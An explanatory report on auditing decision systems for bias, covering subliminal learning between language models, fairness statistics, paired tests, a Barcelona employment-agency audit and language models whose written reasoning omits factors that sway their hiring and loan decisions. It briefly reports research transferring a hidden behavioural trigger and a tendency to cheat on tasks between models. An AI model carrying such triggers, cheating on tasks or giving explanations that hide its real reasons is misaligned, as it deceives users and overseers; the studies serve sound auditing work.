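Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher model's preferences passed to a student model through lists of numbers mostly when both started from the same model. Researchers now disagree about how strict this requirement is.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports the original finding. It describes experiments with two families of open models, Qwen and OLMo, in which a student from each family was trained on numbers generated by a teacher from the other. After training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred cats, the Qwen student named cats in 1.2% of answers, down from 2.0%. Preferences for dogs and tigers did not transfer either, and there was also no transfer from Qwen teachers to OLMo students.

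With far more data, a weak effect does appear in a student built on a different model from the teacher's. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million number lists from a Qwen teacher that preferred cats. A student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. A Llama student named them in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training. Each setting had only one run, though smaller experiments with two runs per student showed the same gap.

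*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the teacher and student need not share starting weights, training data, size or architecture. It studied base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. Most of the other studies used chat models, so its results may conflict with theirs less than they seem to. It also found that in some models the frequencies of the numbers alone carry much of the signal. This fits poorly with the finding by Cloud and colleagues that shuffling the numbers in each answer destroys the effect, since shuffling leaves the frequencies unchanged.

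A separate dispute concerns the method of training. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap way to retrain a large model. LoRA leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a small correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

α controls the size of the correction, and B and A are narrow tables of numbers whose width, r, is called the rank. A W₀ with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns contains 16 million numbers, but a correction of rank 8 requires training only 64,000.

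Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was weak at very low and very high LoRA ranks and disappeared when they retrained all of the weights. It also depended on the standard instruction before each question. In one setting, a Qwen student named wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same instruction as in training, but in 13% when given none. The figure before training was 9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* contradicts this, reporting that the effect does not require LoRA.

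Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe report that some of their Llama 3.1 students named the teacher's animal almost every time. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many number lists and tuned the training settings for each model, which may explain the difference.

It seems most likely that a shared starting model makes the effect much stronger but isn't strictly necessary, and that small changes to the training can make it appear or vanish. It would be unwise to count on it vanishing. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites other work in which preferences passed between model families more readily through ordinary text than through numbers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports transferring more complicated traits, including a hidden trigger for unusual behaviour and a tendency to cheat on tasks, although the results depended heavily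 on the exact set-up.

Prejudice against a group of job applicants is a different kind of trait from a favourite animal, and it may not pass between models as easily. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues named the simplicity of the traits they studied as a limitation. These experiments also give little reason to worry about a credit model that learns from a bank's own loan records. They matter more for a company that trains one language model on text written by another, especially if both started from the same model. An inspector could read every line of that text, find nothing about race or sex, and still not know whether the new model had inherited a bias.

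## How to test a system by its outputs

An output audit judges a system by its decisions on known inputs, and an auditor can run one even after finding nothing wrong in the code, the weights or the training data. There are two main kinds, and a model can fail one badly while passing the other. An outcome comparison checks whether decisions about many people differ between groups. A paired test submits two versions of one case that differ only in a cue to a protected attribute, such as the applicant's name, and checks whether the decision changes.

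### Selection rates and the four-fifths threshold

The simplest outcome comparison uses the selection rate, which is the share of a group that gets the favourable decision. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, give the example of a benefit that goes to 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 67/90, or about 0.74.

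That is below the four-fifths threshold that Feldman and colleagues built into their leakage test. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), American agencies will "generally" treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, which allows for exceptions.

The rule comes from guidelines issued in 1978 and may soon lose its official status. The US Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines are unlawful, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then deleted references to them from its hiring regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) also plans to rescind them, effective January 2027 according to the National Law Review. Auditors outside the United States also use the threshold as a benchmark, so it will probably stay in use even if the guidelines are rescinded.

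The impact ratio can look fair or unfair depending on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. If a bank approves 98% of one group and 96% of another, the impact ratio for approvals is 0.98, close to parity, but the bank refuses the second group twice as often as the first.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Selection rates don't measure whether the decisions were right. A lender might also compare how often it refuses people in each group who would have repaid, or approves people who go on to default. Differences between groups in these rates are called error-rate gaps.

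The measures conflict when the groups have different base rates, which means the outcome is more common in one group. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 600 in group A and 300 in group B would repay. The table compares three ways of choosing among them. Each cell gives group A's figure, then group B's.

| | Perfect foresight | Equal approval rates | A realistic model |
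| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People approved | 600, 300 | 450, 450 | 600, 300 |
| Impact ratio for B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Share of good payers approved | 100%, 100% | 75%, 100% | 80%, 80% |
| Share of defaulters approved | 0%, 0% | 0%, 21% | 30%, 9% |
| Share of approved people who repay | 100%, 100% | 100%, 67% | 80%, 80% |

A lender with perfect foresight would still fall far below the four-fifths threshold. It could approve 45% of each group only by turning away 150 people in group A who would repay and lending to 150 in group B who would default. The realistic model approves the same share of people who would repay in both groups, and the same share of its approved applicants repay. But it approves 120 of the 400 defaulters in group A and only 60 of the 700 in group B.

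That last gap follows from arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group who would repay, t the share of those good payers whom the model approves, and v the share of approved people who repay. The approved good payers are then pt of the group, the approved defaulters are pt(1 − v)/v, and the share of defaulters approved is

[p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × t.

If t and v are the same in both groups but p differs, this share must differ too, unless the model approves no defaulters or nobody who would repay. Better training can shrink the gap by bringing v closer to 1, but it can't make all three measures equal while the model still approves some defaulters.

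*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) reports a similar conflict in real records. The researchers trained models to predict who earns more than $50,000. On the standard Adult dataset, an ordinary model's selection rates for men and women differed by 17 percentage points, and the shares of actual high earners it recognised differed by 8 points. When they trained a version that had to keep the selection rates close together, the gap in selection rates fell to 0.4 points, but the gap in high earners recognised rose to 32.

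To choose between the measures, an auditor has to decide why the base rates differ and whether the labels can be trusted. Error rates are only as reliable as the outcomes used to calculate them. For example, an auditor who checked the hospital software's predictions against recorded costs would have found little wrong.

The bank also has no outcomes for the applicants it refused. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas and colleagues, calls this the selective labels problem. The bank could approve a random sample of applicants to estimate the missing outcomes, but companies rarely do this, and it raises its own ethical concerns.

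If approved women default less often than approved men, it doesn't follow that the bank set a stricter cutoff for women, as the chapter explains. Suppose the bank approves everyone with a default risk below 10%. Half of the approved women have a risk of 2% and half a risk of 6%, while half of the approved men have a risk of 4% and half a risk of 8%. The women default 4% of the time and the men 6%, even though the bank applied the same cutoff to everyone.

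### Field experiments and paired tests

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development pioneered paired tests in the 1970s to study how sellers and landlords treated members of minorities. In a later study by Ayres and Siegelman, 38 testers visited about 150 car dealerships in pairs that differed in race or sex. Both testers in a pair followed a script, wore similar clothes and bargained for the same model of car. Dealers' final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than their offers to white men.

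Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) applied the method in writing by answering job advertisements with fictitious résumés. Some had names such as Emily and Greg, and others had names such as Lakisha and Jamal. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, an advantage equal to about eight extra years of experience. A 2016 survey listed 30 studies from 15 countries and found pervasive discrimination against racial and ethnic minorities, though studies that find no discrimination are less likely to be published.

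Critics have asked whether employers were reacting to race, since a name may also suggest a poor family or just be unfamiliar. Bertrand and Mullainathan gave evidence against these explanations, but the debate has continued. A deeper difficulty is deciding which traits the two versions should share. Ayres and Siegelman controlled what their testers said and wore but not their accents. If dealers charge more to people with a certain accent, that could be considered part of racial discrimination or a separate matter. Holding more traits constant narrows the idea of race being tested and is likely to reduce the measured effect.

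The test is much easier to run on software. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would get suspicious, so experimenters have to vary the details and compare averages. A scoring model that handles each case separately can receive the same application twice with only the name changed. Researchers now run such tests on language models too.

### One model, two opposite results

In an earlier example, a company's model saw only each applicant's district and accepted 90% of group A and 10% of group B, although the two groups were equally qualified. The impact ratio is 10/90, or 0.11, which is an extreme disparity.

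Suppose an auditor takes the same 2,000 applications, changes only the applicant's group on each one, and runs them through the model again. The model never receives the group, so all 2,000 decisions stay the same, and the auditor reports no bias.

That report is correct about the group label, but it doesn't measure the effect of the district, which the auditor held fixed. If the auditor switched the district instead, every decision would change. The auditor could also change the group and then draw a new district typical of that group. The acceptance rate for applicants moved from group A to group B would then fall from 90% to 10%, and the whole gap would reappear.

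A null result in a paired test is evidence only about the cues that the auditor varied. In the résumé experiments, the matched applications also had similar addresses, so *Testing discrimination in practice* suggests that these studies probably understate how much irrelevant characteristics affect callbacks. If an auditor tests a résumé-reading model by swapping only first names, the test can't show whether the model responds to colleges, clubs or verbs like the ones Amazon's models favoured.

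The impact ratio has the opposite weakness, because it can be low even when the selection rule is sensible. We know that 0.11 is unjustified here only because the example assumes equal qualifications. If the job required a licence that 90% of group A and 10% of group B held, a sensible rule would give the same ratio. A gap that size is a strong reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself establish discrimination.

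### Is the difference more than chance?

Suppose an auditor submits 2,500 résumés to a screening model, each once with a man's name and once with a woman's.

| | Woman's version selected | Woman's version rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Man's version selected** | 1,000 | 120 |
| **Man's version rejected** | 60 | 1,320 |

The model selects 44.8% of the men's versions and 42.4% of the women's, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. In 2,320 pairs the name made no difference, so the evidence about direction comes from the other 180. If the model had no overall preference, these flips would fall like coin tosses, with about 90 in each direction. McNemar's statistic, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, measures how far the split is from even. With b flips one way and c the other, it is

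(b − c)² / (b + c) = (120 − 60)² / (120 + 60) = 3,600 / 180 = 20.

If only chance were at work, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in about one test in 20 and reach 20 or more in about one in 100,000, so chance is not a serious explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is 1.4 to 3.4 points.

Pairing makes the test far more sensitive. If an auditor had found the same two selection rates among 2,500 real men and 2,500 real women, the difference would not have been statistically significant, because the applicants would also have differed in ways other than sex. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like this one, an auditor needs roughly 980 pairs, or 6,700 unpaired people of each sex.

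The impact ratio here is 0.95, well above four-fifths. This is consistent with McNemar's statistic, which measures how sure we can be that a gap exists, while the ratio measures how big it is. A gap of 2.4 points is small for one applicant, but over a million applications from women, it would mean 24,000 fewer selections.

Because the name was the only difference within each pair, the test shows that the name caused the flips, though only for the names and résumés tested. An outcome comparison can't show this. An auditor should use many names, in case one of them carries another association, and should look at the flips job by job. If the 60 flips in favour of women were all for nursing jobs, the system would have two opposite biases that the average doesn't show.

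The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, but 50 résumés used 50 times each give weaker evidence than 2,500 different ones. Some systems also give varying answers to the same input, which adds flips in both directions. These flips make a real gap harder to detect but don't create a false one.

### Comparing like with like

When outcomes differ between groups, auditors often compare people who are similar in the factors that can legitimately affect the decision, such as the job they applied for. Suppose a firm accepts half of the applicants for engineering jobs and a tenth of those for sales jobs, regardless of sex. If 800 men and 200 women apply for engineering and 200 men and 800 women apply for sales, the firm accepts 42% of the men and 18% of the women. The impact ratio is 0.43 overall but 1 within each job. Unless the firm steered women towards sales, its screening didn't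 cause the gap.

The same adjustment can hide real bias. The model that accepted 90% of group A and 10% of group B did so by accepting everyone in the north and nobody in the south. An auditor who adjusts for district compares the groups within each district and finds no gap, because district is the proxy that produced it.

*Testing discrimination in practice* calls regression a brittle way to check whether a decision-maker used a protected attribute, because the control variables may together reconstruct that attribute. With enough control variables, this can happen without anyone noticing. The paper describes a pay dispute in which women earn less than men in equivalent positions, and the company replies that the gap vanishes after controlling for performance reviews. That reply settles little until somebody explains why the reviews differ by sex.

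An auditor can't identify the legitimate factors from statistics alone, and has to argue that each one matters for the job and wasn't shaped by the organisation's own unfair treatment. A required licence usually meets both conditions, but a manager's rating may well fail the second. Publishing the gap with and without each disputed factor helps readers see how much adjusting for that factor changes the gap.

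*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis by Ferrara (2026), describes a test for rankings whose formula is secret. The test first removes the parts of the ranking and the protected attribute that the observable features can explain. It then measures whether the remainders are still associated, including in nonlinear ways. This improves on comparing raw rates, but the result still depends on which features the auditor accepts as explanations.

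### When nobody recorded race

Organisations often lack the records of race needed to compare outcomes. American law generally forbids lenders from asking about race except on mortgage applications, and many applicants leave such questions blank.

Official data are shrinking as well. Since 1966, American companies with at least 100 employees have had to send the EEOC a yearly count of their workers by race and sex. The agency used these counts to guide its enforcement priorities and some investigations, according to Olson and Savage's *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the requirement may encourage employers to discriminate. In December 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to end it, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The counts cover employees but not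 rejected applicants, so selection rates could never be calculated from them. But the EEOC also plans to drop the record-keeping requirements attached to the four-fifths guidelines, as Constangy's *The Big Ten* notes, and those requirements bear more directly on hiring.

Auditors without such data often estimate race from surnames and addresses. The usual American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts from census figures on the races of people with a given surname and updates them with the address:

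P(race | surname, place) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(place | race).

In the town with the two banks, 80% of the minority and 20% of the majority live in the East. Suppose that 30% of people with a certain surname belong to the minority. For someone with that name in the East, the two products are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for the minority and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for the majority, so the estimated chance of belonging to the minority is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. In the West it is 10%.

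The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each race. It is also less accurate for some groups than for others. Many Black and white Americans share surnames, so the method relies heavily on address to distinguish them and tends to misclassify Black people in mostly white neighbourhoods.

When an auditor infers race from a proxy, errors can make a disparity look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose the auditor knows only the districts of applicants to Bank B, which penalises the East, and to a hypothetical Bank C, which approves 50% of the majority and 25% of the minority wherever they live. The auditor could assign each person the more likely race, or count each person as partly one race and partly the other, in proportion to the probabilities.

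| | True gap | Gap using the more likely race | Gap using probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank B, which uses district | 15 points | 25 points | 15 points |
| Bank C, which uses race | 25 points | 15 points | 9 points |

The first approach overstates Bank B's gap because it compares the two districts, and Bank B bases its decisions on district. Both approaches understate the gap at Bank C, where race matters and district doesn't. Using probabilities gives the right answer for Bank B but makes the error for Bank C worse. An auditor who doesn't know how a bank decides can't tell which row applies, and should check the estimates against people whose race is known.

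### Small groups and limited queries

Small samples cause false alarms. Suppose a system gives every applicant a 50% chance of acceptance. If an auditor compares two groups of 20 people, one group will fall below the four-fifths threshold 46% of the time by luck. With two groups of 200, this happens about 3% of the time.

Ferrara argues that a fixed threshold errs in both directions, flagging noise in small groups and missing real disparities in large ones. The problem grows when auditors examine combinations such as older Black women, because each further division leaves fewer people. The thesis proposes using a standard significance test for large groups and a Bayesian method for small ones, and reporting the smallest disparity detectable with the data. For two groups of 20 with selection rates near 50%, a gap has to reach about 31 percentage points to be significant in an ordinary test.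 An auditor who finds no significant gap in a sample that small should report that the result is inconclusive.

Outside auditors can often make only a limited number of queries, because each one costs money or the system's owner restricts access. Pitsiorlas and colleagues studied audits that examine one decision at a time and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. They set a tolerance of 5 percentage points and, after each query, compared the best-fitting explanation with a gap above 5 points to the best-fitting explanation with a smaller gap. They declared a violation if the first fit the data 16 times better, declared compliance if the second fit about five times better, and stopped without a verdict after at most 4,000 queries.

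This saved many queries when the gap was far above the tolerance. On the Adult data, where selection rates differed by 17 points, the audit needed 191 queries on average and was right in all 20 runs. On Californian census data, with a gap of 9 points, it needed 2,349 on average and was undecided in a quarter of the runs. The hardest case was an 8-point gap in the share of high earners whom the ordinary Adult model recognised, where the audit was undecided in 80% of the runs. A fixed sample of 3,362 people gave the right answer every time, but it included every high earner in the test data, and the researchers had calculated the right answer from those same people.

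Access to the model's raw scores, as well as its yes-or-no decisions, cut the average number of queries for selection rates on the Californian data to 708. It did not consistently help with the other measure.

Another way to save queries is to choose them well. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) train two small stand-in models that both closely match all the audited system's answers so far. One is trained to show the largest gap between groups that those answers allow, and the other the smallest. The true gap should lie between the two. The auditor then submits the texts on which the stand-ins disagree most, retrains both models with the new answers, and repeats until the range is narrow.

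The gap in these experiments is the difference between the two groups in AUC, the ranking measure used in the X-ray studies. For a hate-speech detector, the method estimated the gap to within 0.02 after 144 queries on average, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling balanced across groups. But the researchers had deliberately built a severe bias into that detector. For GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model asked to infer people's professions from biographies, the method needed 340 queries and ordinary sampling needed 1,748. With a looser target of 0.05, they needed 148 and 212, a saving that hardly justifies the extra effort.

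These methods reduce the number of queries an auditor needs, but not the amount of data. In each experiment, Hartmann and colleagues started with about 50,000 texts for which they already knew the right answer and the group concerned. An auditor who has to collect that information may spend more on it than on the queries.

Auditors who work with a company's cooperation depend on what the company gives them. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* contrasts two early audits of hiring software. HireVue hired a firm that examined only the documents for one assessment and did not analyse the company's data independently. Researchers at Northeastern University examined seven models from Pymetrics, some chosen at random, without telling the company beforehand what they would look at. Brookings advises auditors not to assume good faith, which seems right, since a company that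 picks the test cases can pick ones that give the result it wants.

### Auditing a public employment agency

Most of these difficulties turn up in one recent audit. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment agency, which matches job seekers with employers. She works at Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems, and describes the study as the first independent audit of such a system from end to end. It covers seven stages:

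1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to one analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into keywords and filters.
4. The analyst searches for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.
5. TalentClue returns the profiles that match.
6. The analyst reviews them and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides.

The data contain about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. They include sex, age, country of origin, education, sector, salary band, type of contract and how far the candidate got. They don't include qualifications, skills or work experience. Sex is missing from 24% of the entries and country of origin from 14.5%.

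Galdón-Clavell used an official survey to compare the candidates with Barcelona's labour force. She then calculated impact ratios for different groups, tested them for statistical significance, and repeated the comparisons for each year and within sectors, salary bands, contract types and age groups. She compared only outcomes and did not run a paired test.

Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the agency doesn't systematically collect employers' decisions, so the figure for hires is probably based on incomplete records.

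The shortlists were less even.

| Vacancies or candidates | Comparison group shortlisted | Other group shortlisted | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salary below €15,000 | Men, 9.44% | Women, 9.53% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | Men, 9.45% | Women, 7.43% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | Men, 8.12% | Women, 6.74% | 0.83 |
| Part-time jobs | Men, 11.74% | Women, 12.12% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | Men, 11.87% | Women, 9.00% | 0.76 |
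| All vacancies | Men, 11.89% | Non-binary candidates, 3.51% | 0.30 |
| All vacancies | Spanish candidates, 10.27% | Candidates from other EU countries, 5.80% | 0.56 |
| All vacancies | Spanish candidates, 10.27% | Candidates from outside the EU, 6.48% | 0.63 |

Women did about as well as men for low-paid and part-time work but worse for better-paid and full-time jobs. The vacancies they were matched with also paid less, with an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men. This pay difference held in 15 of 20 sectors and was statistically significant in 12, so sector doesn't fully explain it. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the candidates matched with vacancies but 14.6% of those shortlisted. In health care, women's share rose by 4.9 percentage points between matching and shortlisting.

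Among people aged 46 to 55, the agency shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women, the widest gap of any age group. The data included no candidates over 55, although that group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Galdón-Clavell acknowledges that this may be because of how the data was cleaned or cut off. Candidates with higher education were about 40% less likely to be shortlisted than those who had only finished secondary school. Since women outnumber men among the better educated, a preference against overqualified candidates would lower women's shortlisting rate even if nobody considered sex.

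Some of the results are weakly supported. The result for non-binary candidates rests on 285 entries, of which ten led to a shortlist. The study counts 242 candidates from outside the EU and says the agency forwarded 0.077% of them to employers. Both figures can't be right if they refer to the same entries, because even one candidate out of 242 would be 0.41%. Galdón-Clavell treats both sets of findings as indicative only. The results by salary and contract type rest on much larger samples.

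The gap between men and women in shortlisting fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate halved, from about 18% to 9%. Halving everyone's rate would by itself have cut the gap to about 3.3 points, so the rest of the fall has another cause, perhaps a change in who applied or in how analysts chose. An auditor who saw only the 2017 results would have formed a very different impression of the agency from one who saw only the 2022 results.

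The study can't show what caused the gap in full-time jobs. Candidates don't choose which vacancies the agency considers them for, so the gap isn't simply because women applied for fewer of those jobs. Differences in experience could explain some of it, but the data don't cover experience. TalentClue's ranking method is secret, even from the agency. The platform also lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody recorded whether they did. Galdón-Clavell recommends that agencies log their search terms, record qualifications, and refuse to buy software if the vendor won't supply the information needed to audit it.

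## Language models and the reasons they leave out

A language model that screens job applications can explain each decision in writing, unlike a credit-scoring model or the ranking software at Barcelona's employment agency. But researchers have repeatedly found factors that change a model's decisions and don't appear in its explanations. An auditor therefore can't just read the explanations instead of submitting thousands of paired applications.

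### Proxies in free text

Someone can check a credit model's fixed list of features for proxies, but a language model receives whole documents and can respond to anything in them, including names, dialect, clubs and writing style. Deleting the name from a résumé leaves the other cues in place. Human readers pick up such cues too. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites a study in which employers filling male-dominated jobs were less likely to hire women whose cover letters used less feminine language.

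Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, measured how much information about gender and ethnicity remains in a résumé without a name. They had a language model write 100 résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore, then made 40 versions of each to represent men and women of four ethnic groups. The versions differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies.

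Language models could easily tell the groups apart. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 for identifying ethnicity, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and languages alone were enough. Identifying gender took more clues. The score rose from 0.47 with only languages to 0.77 when activities were added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. Weak proxies combine in the same way when a browsing history reveals someone's sex.

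The researchers then had 18 models choose between candidates or score them. Versions suggesting Chinese or Caucasian candidates generally did best, and those suggesting Malay or Indian candidates did worst. The gap between the most and least favoured groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points.

Tan and colleagues chose deliberately stereotypical cues, such as volunteering at a mosque, so real résumés may produce smaller gaps. Some of the cues could also be qualifications. Membership in a robotics club, for example, suggests technical interest as well as a male applicant. To test whether qualifications explained the gaps, the researchers gave four models résumés that differed only in the languages listed, for jobs with no stated language requirement. The models still favored the version associated with Chinese candidates most often. Language skills could still have counted as a qualification,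 because Mandarin might be useful in a mostly Chinese city even if the advertisement doesn't mention it.

### Why a written reason is one more output

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, calculating each from all the text so far. If somebody asks it to reason before deciding, it writes the reasoning this way and then the decision. Researchers call the written reasoning a chain of thought.

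The model's written reasoning can affect its decision, because the model calculates the decision from text that includes that reasoning. But the text also includes the applicant's name and hobbies, which can affect the decision directly or by influencing which arguments the model writes down. Nothing in the procedure makes the model list everything that influenced it.

One of the loan applications in the study by Arcuschin and colleagues came from a janitor with an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rejected him, citing possible fraud and an income "exceptionally high for a janitor". When it described him as African American, the model approved him, citing the same figure as a "strong income level". Someone who read only one of these explanations would find it reasonable.

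In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) looked for omitted reasons in language models' hiring decisions. In one setting, Claude Sonnet 4 chose Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11% more often than otherwise identical white and male ones. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, but neither appeared as a factor in the model's reasoning for any of them.

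### Searching for biases that go unmentioned

Karvonen and Marks knew which biases they were looking for. Arcuschin and colleagues built an automated search that doesn't need a list of suspects. They call what it finds an unverbalized bias, meaning a factor that shifts a model's decisions but that its reasoning seldom cites. The search has five steps:

1. **Suggest factors.** A program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar cases and picks three from each. Another language model reads these 30 and suggests factors that might sway a decision, such as the applicant's gender or tone. It doesn't see any of the tested model's answers.
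2. **Write paired versions.** A language model rewrites each application twice, to strengthen the factor in one version and to weaken or reverse it in the other. A further model rejects factors whose versions also differ in other ways.
3. **Drop what the model openly cites.** The tested model decides on the original applications. If it gives a factor as a reason in more than 30% of its responses, the search drops that factor.
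4. **Count the flips.** The tested model decides on both versions, and McNemar's test shows whether the flips go mostly one way. The search starts with about 200 applications and adds more in stages, dropping factors that are unlikely to reach significance.
5. **Read the reasons for the flips.** A language model checks the reasoning wherever the decision changed. If it cites the factor in more than 30% of these cases, the search drops the factor.

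Testing many factors creates a risk of false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, 100 harmless factors would produce about five false alarms. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the threshold by the number of factors, so each of 100 factors would have to meet a 0.05% threshold.

To test the search, the researchers instructed one of Google's Gemma models to apply a particular bias, either secretly or openly. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly left out all 40 open ones.

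They then ran it on seven models and three tasks, using 1,336 résumés for a software job, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. It found 52 unverbalized biases, with effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points. (Some of these are different tests of the same thing, such as changing an applicant's pronouns and changing the first name.)

In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version of a loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It wrote that his debts were an insurmountable concern when it rejected the application, and that his creditworthiness outweighed them when it approved it. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than those from the majority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision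 flipped.

This is good evidence that religion affected the decisions, but weaker evidence that the model left out its real reasons. The published figures imply about 350 flips, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. Arcuschin and colleagues ran the models with some randomness, so a decision could change by chance. If chance produced 130 flips in each direction, religion accounts for about 90 of the 350, or 26%. A model that cited religion exactly when it affected the decision would therefore still have been below the 30% limit.

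The result for ethnicity, which includes the janitor's application, is more convincing. Claude Sonnet 4 approved minority applicants 6 percentage points more often. The same arithmetic gives about 120 flips in their favour and 30 against, so ethnicity would account for around 60% of the flips. The reasoning cited ethnicity in 1.7%.

All of the unverbalized gender effects favoured women, and all of the unverbalized race or ethnicity effects favoured minorities. Excluding xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, there were 22 gender effects and 21 race or ethnicity effects. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" descriptively, so these shifts aren't necessarily unfair. The hiring test used only one occupation, so it can't show whether the models would also favour women for nursing jobs.

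The search found no unverbalized biases in Grok in university admissions. Grok mentioned race and sex much more often than the other models did, so the search dropped those factors. For one factor related to race, GPT-4.1 mentioned race in 6% of its ordinary responses and Grok in 67.5%. Grok sometimes counted an applicant's background in their favour and sometimes called it irrelevant. The search treats both as citing the factor, although race might still influence a model that calls it irrelevant.

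Whether a model mentions a factor also depends on the task. In three models, good English raised loan approval rates by 2 to 5 percentage points, but the models seldom mentioned it. In a follow-up test on hiring, it raised the interview rate by 21.5 points, and the model cited it in 79% of responses. This difference makes some sense, because an employer has more obvious reasons than a lender to care about an applicant's English.

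The search can miss a bias if the model used to suggest possible biases doesn't include it. It can also misclassify a model whose reasoning mentions a proxy. For example, the reasoning might list an applicant's volunteering at a mosque as a strength without mentioning religion, but a reader could still infer that religion might have mattered.

### Realistic prompts and résumé scores

Earlier researchers had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed most racial and gender bias from language models' hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks confirmed this with short, artificial prompts. They then added the kind of information a real employer might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page.

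The gaps came back even though the models were still instructed not to discriminate. When given details about Meta, three leading commercial models chose Black candidates for interview 6 to 9% more often than white ones. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, grew from 2% to 11%. The models also favoured women over men, usually by a smaller margin.

The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers removed the praise for diversity from Meta's description of its culture, which had seemed a likely explanation. The models also favoured Black candidates when the résumés had no names and the only cue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, did better than those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

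An, Huang and colleagues (2024) got a less uniform result from a different test in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés for entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. Each résumé had randomly drawn work experience, education and skills, and a name suggesting the applicant's race and sex.

| Applicant | Average score compared with white men | Chance of scoring at least 80, compared with white men |
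| --- | --- | --- |
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 points |

These differences are small, given that about 35% of all applicants scored at least 80. An auditor who compared only Black and white applicants would have found an even smaller gap of 0.07 points, because the advantage for Black women nearly cancelled the penalty for Black men. The researchers later tested four more models. According to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five models favoured women, and most scored Black men below white men.

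### Results that point the other way

The best-known evidence of prejudice against Black people in language models comes from how they respond to dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models short texts in African American English or Standard American English and asked about the people who wrote them. In some pairs, the two texts had the same meaning. For example, one began "I be so happy when I wake up" and the other "I am so happy when I wake up", and neither mentioned race.

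Researchers tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so the results are now about older systems. The three oldest models associated African American English with words such as "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which also appear in surveys of Americans' racial stereotypes from 1933 and 1951. All the models matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder case, the models also chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in African American English.

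When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the answers were much more positive. The contrast was greatest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which developers had trained with human feedback. People rated answers, and the developers adjusted the model towards those with better ratings. The stereotypes in these two models' answers were all positive when the question named the group and all negative when only the dialect indicated it.

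Hofmann and colleagues found that a general bias against dialects or errors could not adequately explain the stereotypes. They tested for such a bias using other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts containing random errors.

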